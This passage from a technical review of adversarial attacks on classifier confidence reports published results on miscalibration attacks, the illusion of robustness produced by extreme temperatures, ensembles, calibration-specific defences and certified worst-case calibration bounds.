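Obadinma and colleagues tested temperature scaling against their black-box maximum miscalibration attack, which raises confidence in errors and lowers it in correct answers. On CIFAR-100, the attack raised a ResNet-50's ECE from 0.052 to 0.606 without temperature scaling and from 0.034 to 0.643 with it. On the traffic-sign dataset, the attack raised ECE from 0.019 to 0.396 even with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling helps on clean images, but it doesn't undo an attack that raises confidence in some predictions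 and lowers it in others.

### Extreme confidence can look like robustness

An extreme temperature can make a classifier appear much harder to attack. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with text classifiers in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, mainly using DeBERTa, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Many attacks on text try word or character changes and keep those that shift the model's probabilities in the desired direction. If confidence is always close to 1, most changes hardly affect it, so the search has little to guide it.

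Raina and colleagues made the model overconfident by setting a temperature far below 1 after training. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96%, while average confidence rose from 97.08% to 99.98%. Under one word-replacement attack, accuracy was 20.42% for the original model and 59.29% for the overconfident one. A temperature far above 1 lowered confidence to almost exactly 50% and raised accuracy under the same attack to only 25.17%.

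The overconfident model cannot be more robust than the original, because it gives every text the same label. Any altered review that fools one also fools the other. The overconfident model appears more robust because the attack fails to find many of these reviews. Raina and colleagues show that an attacker can remove most of this apparent gain by choosing a suitable temperature before searching.

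Some forms of adversarial training unintentionally cause the same problem. With ordinary PGD training, the text classifier's accuracy under the word-replacement attack was 26.70%. When Raina and colleagues also normalised the gradients during training, accuracy under attack rose to 64.45%, but average confidence on clean reviews rose to 99.96%. Normalising gradients without adversarial training gave an accuracy of 53.03% under the same attack. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend testing several temperatures in any robustness evaluation. They also report that a higher temperature during training, unlike one applied afterwards, can improve genuine robustness.

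Extreme confidence can disable FGSM on images because computers round very small numbers to zero. For a two-class model, temperature changes the size of the loss gradient but not its sign at any pixel, so in exact arithmetic FGSM takes the same step at every temperature. At T = 0.01, however, a correct answer with a margin of 1.1 has a scaled margin of 110, and the other class's probability is too small for a standard 32-bit number, so it becomes zero. The loss gradient is then also zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

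An evaluator would then find that accuracy had held up at a confidence of 1, but only because the attack had not changed the image. Recording how many pixels changed would reveal the problem. Dividing the scaled logits by 100 before computing the gradient restores the attack.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks. If g_m is the input gradient of network m's probability for the ensemble's predicted class, the largest first-order increase that a step of size ε can produce in an ensemble of M networks is

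$$\epsilon\,\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m \Bigr\rVert_1 \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \epsilon\,\lVert g_m \rVert_1$$

The right-hand side is the average increase the attacker would get by altering the image separately for each network. Against an ensemble, the attacker must use the same pixel changes on every network, and the networks' gradients partly cancel where they disagree. The gradients cancel little if the networks share the same weaknesses.

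Galil and El-Yaniv tested white-box ACE on ensembles of ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. The table again gives AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Networks averaged | Accuracy | Clean | ε = 0.0005 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 269.0 | 555.4 |
| 3 | 77.20% | 65.3 | 176.9 | 533.4 |
| 5 | 77.61% | 63.8 | 154.8 | 523.3 |
| 10 | 77.82% | 63.0 | 133.7 | 510.5 |

At ε = 0.0005, the single network's ranking is worse than random, but the ten-network ensemble's is still much better than random. At ε = 0.005, even the ensemble offers little protection. It also takes about ten times as much computation to run as a single network.

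In the black-box setting, an ensemble of five ResNet-50s helped considerably when the attacker computed the gradient using other ResNet-50s. At ε = 0.005, the ensemble had an AURC of 279.1, compared with 436.9 for a single ResNet-50. When the attacker used different designs, the ensemble's AURC was 182.1. These tests keep every label unchanged, so they measure only how well confidence is protected.

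An alternative that needs less computation is to run one network several times, randomly disabling some of its units each time (dropout), and average the results. Under black-box ACE at ε = 0.005, MobileNet V2 had an AURC of 212.6 with 30 runs and 213.2 with 10, compared with 236.9 for ordinary softmax confidence.

Combining different architectures in an ensemble doesn't fully protect it from attacks on its confidence. Obadinma and colleagues combined a ResNet-50 with a Vision Transformer and attacked the ensemble with images made to lower the transformer's confidence. The ensemble's average confidence on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.920 to 0.708 under the black-box attack and to 0.637 under the white-box attack. They didn't test whether a similar attack could raise the ensemble's confidence in its errors.

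### Defences designed for attacks on confidence

Obadinma and colleagues propose two defences. The first, adversarial training on calibration attacks, trains the network on images altered to make its predictions overconfident or underconfident without changing the predicted label. The second, compression scaling, adjusts confidence after training. It divides the confidence range into equal bins and maps each bin to a narrower range of higher values, using a different temperature for each adjustment.

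The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 under the black-box maximum miscalibration attack. AAA is an earlier defence that modifies a network's outputs to mislead attackers who search for adversarial inputs by querying the network.

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Ordinary PGD training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
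| AAA | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Training on calibration attacks reduced accuracy less than ordinary PGD training did, but it also protected confidence less. It still lowered ECE after the attack from 0.606 to 0.504. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that training on ACE might improve robustness to ACE, but they didn't test this. AAA's low ECE may come partly from disrupting the attack's search. If so, a white-box attacker could get around the defense.

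Compression scaling has the lowest ECE after the attack, but it doesn't reduce confidence in wrong answers. Obadinma and colleagues assumed that an attack harms an accurate classifier most by lowering its confidence, so they designed the method to raise low scores. This brings confidence in correct answers back up, but it also raises confidence in any low-confidence errors, and errors that the attack has pushed close to 1 stay there. The low ECE is weak evidence of protection, because a confidence of 1 for every answer would give an ECE of only 0.12, lower than any defence in the table achieved under attack.

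Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele proposed in 2020, has a goal better suited to confident errors. As Grabinski and colleagues describe it, the network learns to assign all its probability to the true class for clean images and to spread it evenly over the classes for adversarial ones. A confidence threshold can then reject the adversarial images. If this also works on images the network already misclassifies, an attack meant to raise the network's confidence should instead get the image rejected and sent to a reviewer.

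This defense lowers the network's confidence on altered images so that they are sent for review. It is meant to keep the system from acting on a wrong answer, not to recover the right label. An attacker could still overload reviewers by altering images that the network classifies correctly, because those would also be sent for review.

Another approach is to detect altered images and reject them regardless of the classifier's confidence. Obadinma and colleagues tried three existing detectors on CIFAR-100. The detectors' AUCs were between 0.90 and 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, but only between 0.52 and 0.78 against the version that raises confidence and keeps the label. The white-box version was easier to detect, with AUCs between 0.89 and 0.97, so detection could still catch some attacks on confidence.

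### Bounds on calibration under attack

The defences described so far are not guaranteed to work against a stronger attack. Emde and colleagues try to calculate the worst calibration that any attack within a given limit could cause. Their method assumes that, for every image it covers, no perturbation within the limit can change the predicted label or move the confidence outside a known lower bound, l, and upper bound, u.

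Randomised smoothing can provide both guarantees. It adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and combines the outputs. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image. The guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and they assume a limit on the straight-line length of the perturbation, not on the change to each pixel.

Since the labels can't change, the attacker's worst option for the Brier score is simple. It lowers every right answer to its lower bound and raises every wrong answer to its upper bound. For a version of the score that uses only the predicted class's confidence, the maximum over N images is

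$$\text{Brier}_{\max} = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[\sum_{\text{right}} (1 - l_i)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_i^2\Bigr]$$

This bound is exact for the given confidence ranges. ECE is harder to bound because the errors of right and wrong answers in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose a right answer can have a confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 and a wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.7, with two bins that meet at 0.6. The Brier score is worst when the right answer is at 0.6 and the wrong answer is at 0.7. Both are then in the same bin, and ECE is 0.15. Lowering the wrong answer to 0.59 moves it to the other bin and raises ECE to 0.495.

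Emde and colleagues therefore have to choose the bin and the confidence of every prediction together, and they use a numerical solver to look for the worst combination. The result is an estimate, not a strict guarantee. It may be too low because the solver can miss a worse combination, or too high because the confidence ranges may include values that no real perturbation can produce. The solver found calibration errors up to about 20 percentage points higher than a gradient-based search did, so weaker methods can badly underestimate the worst case.

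The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. The second column converts each limit on perturbation size into the ε, in grey levels, of an FGSM step of the same length. Certified accuracy is the share of images for which the smoothed classifier is right and no perturbation within the limit can change its answer. The last two columns give the estimated worst calibration error after standard adversarial training and after further training on perturbations chosen to increase calibration error.

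| Limit | Equivalent ε | Certified accuracy | Standard | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 83–86% | 10.90% | 10.06% |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 74–78% | 27.83% | 27.22% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 | 56–59% | 49.30% | 42.16% |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 35–38% | 56.36% | 47.08% |

For a step of just under one grey level, the estimated worst calibration error is already about 28%. Training on calibration attacks helps more at larger limits, but the error is still 47% at a limit of 1.00. On ImageNet, Emde and colleagues report improvements of only 1% to 2%.

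An operator who wants to keep mistakes below a confidence threshold could use the upper bound on each image's confidence directly. If the threshold is 0.8 and the upper bound is 0.75, no perturbation within the limit can get that answer accepted. The operator doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. But the calibration bound covers only images whose labels the smoothed classifier can certify, which are usually those where the predicted class has a clear lead. Wrong answers with low confidence, whose confidence has the most room to rise, are therefore the least likely to be covered.
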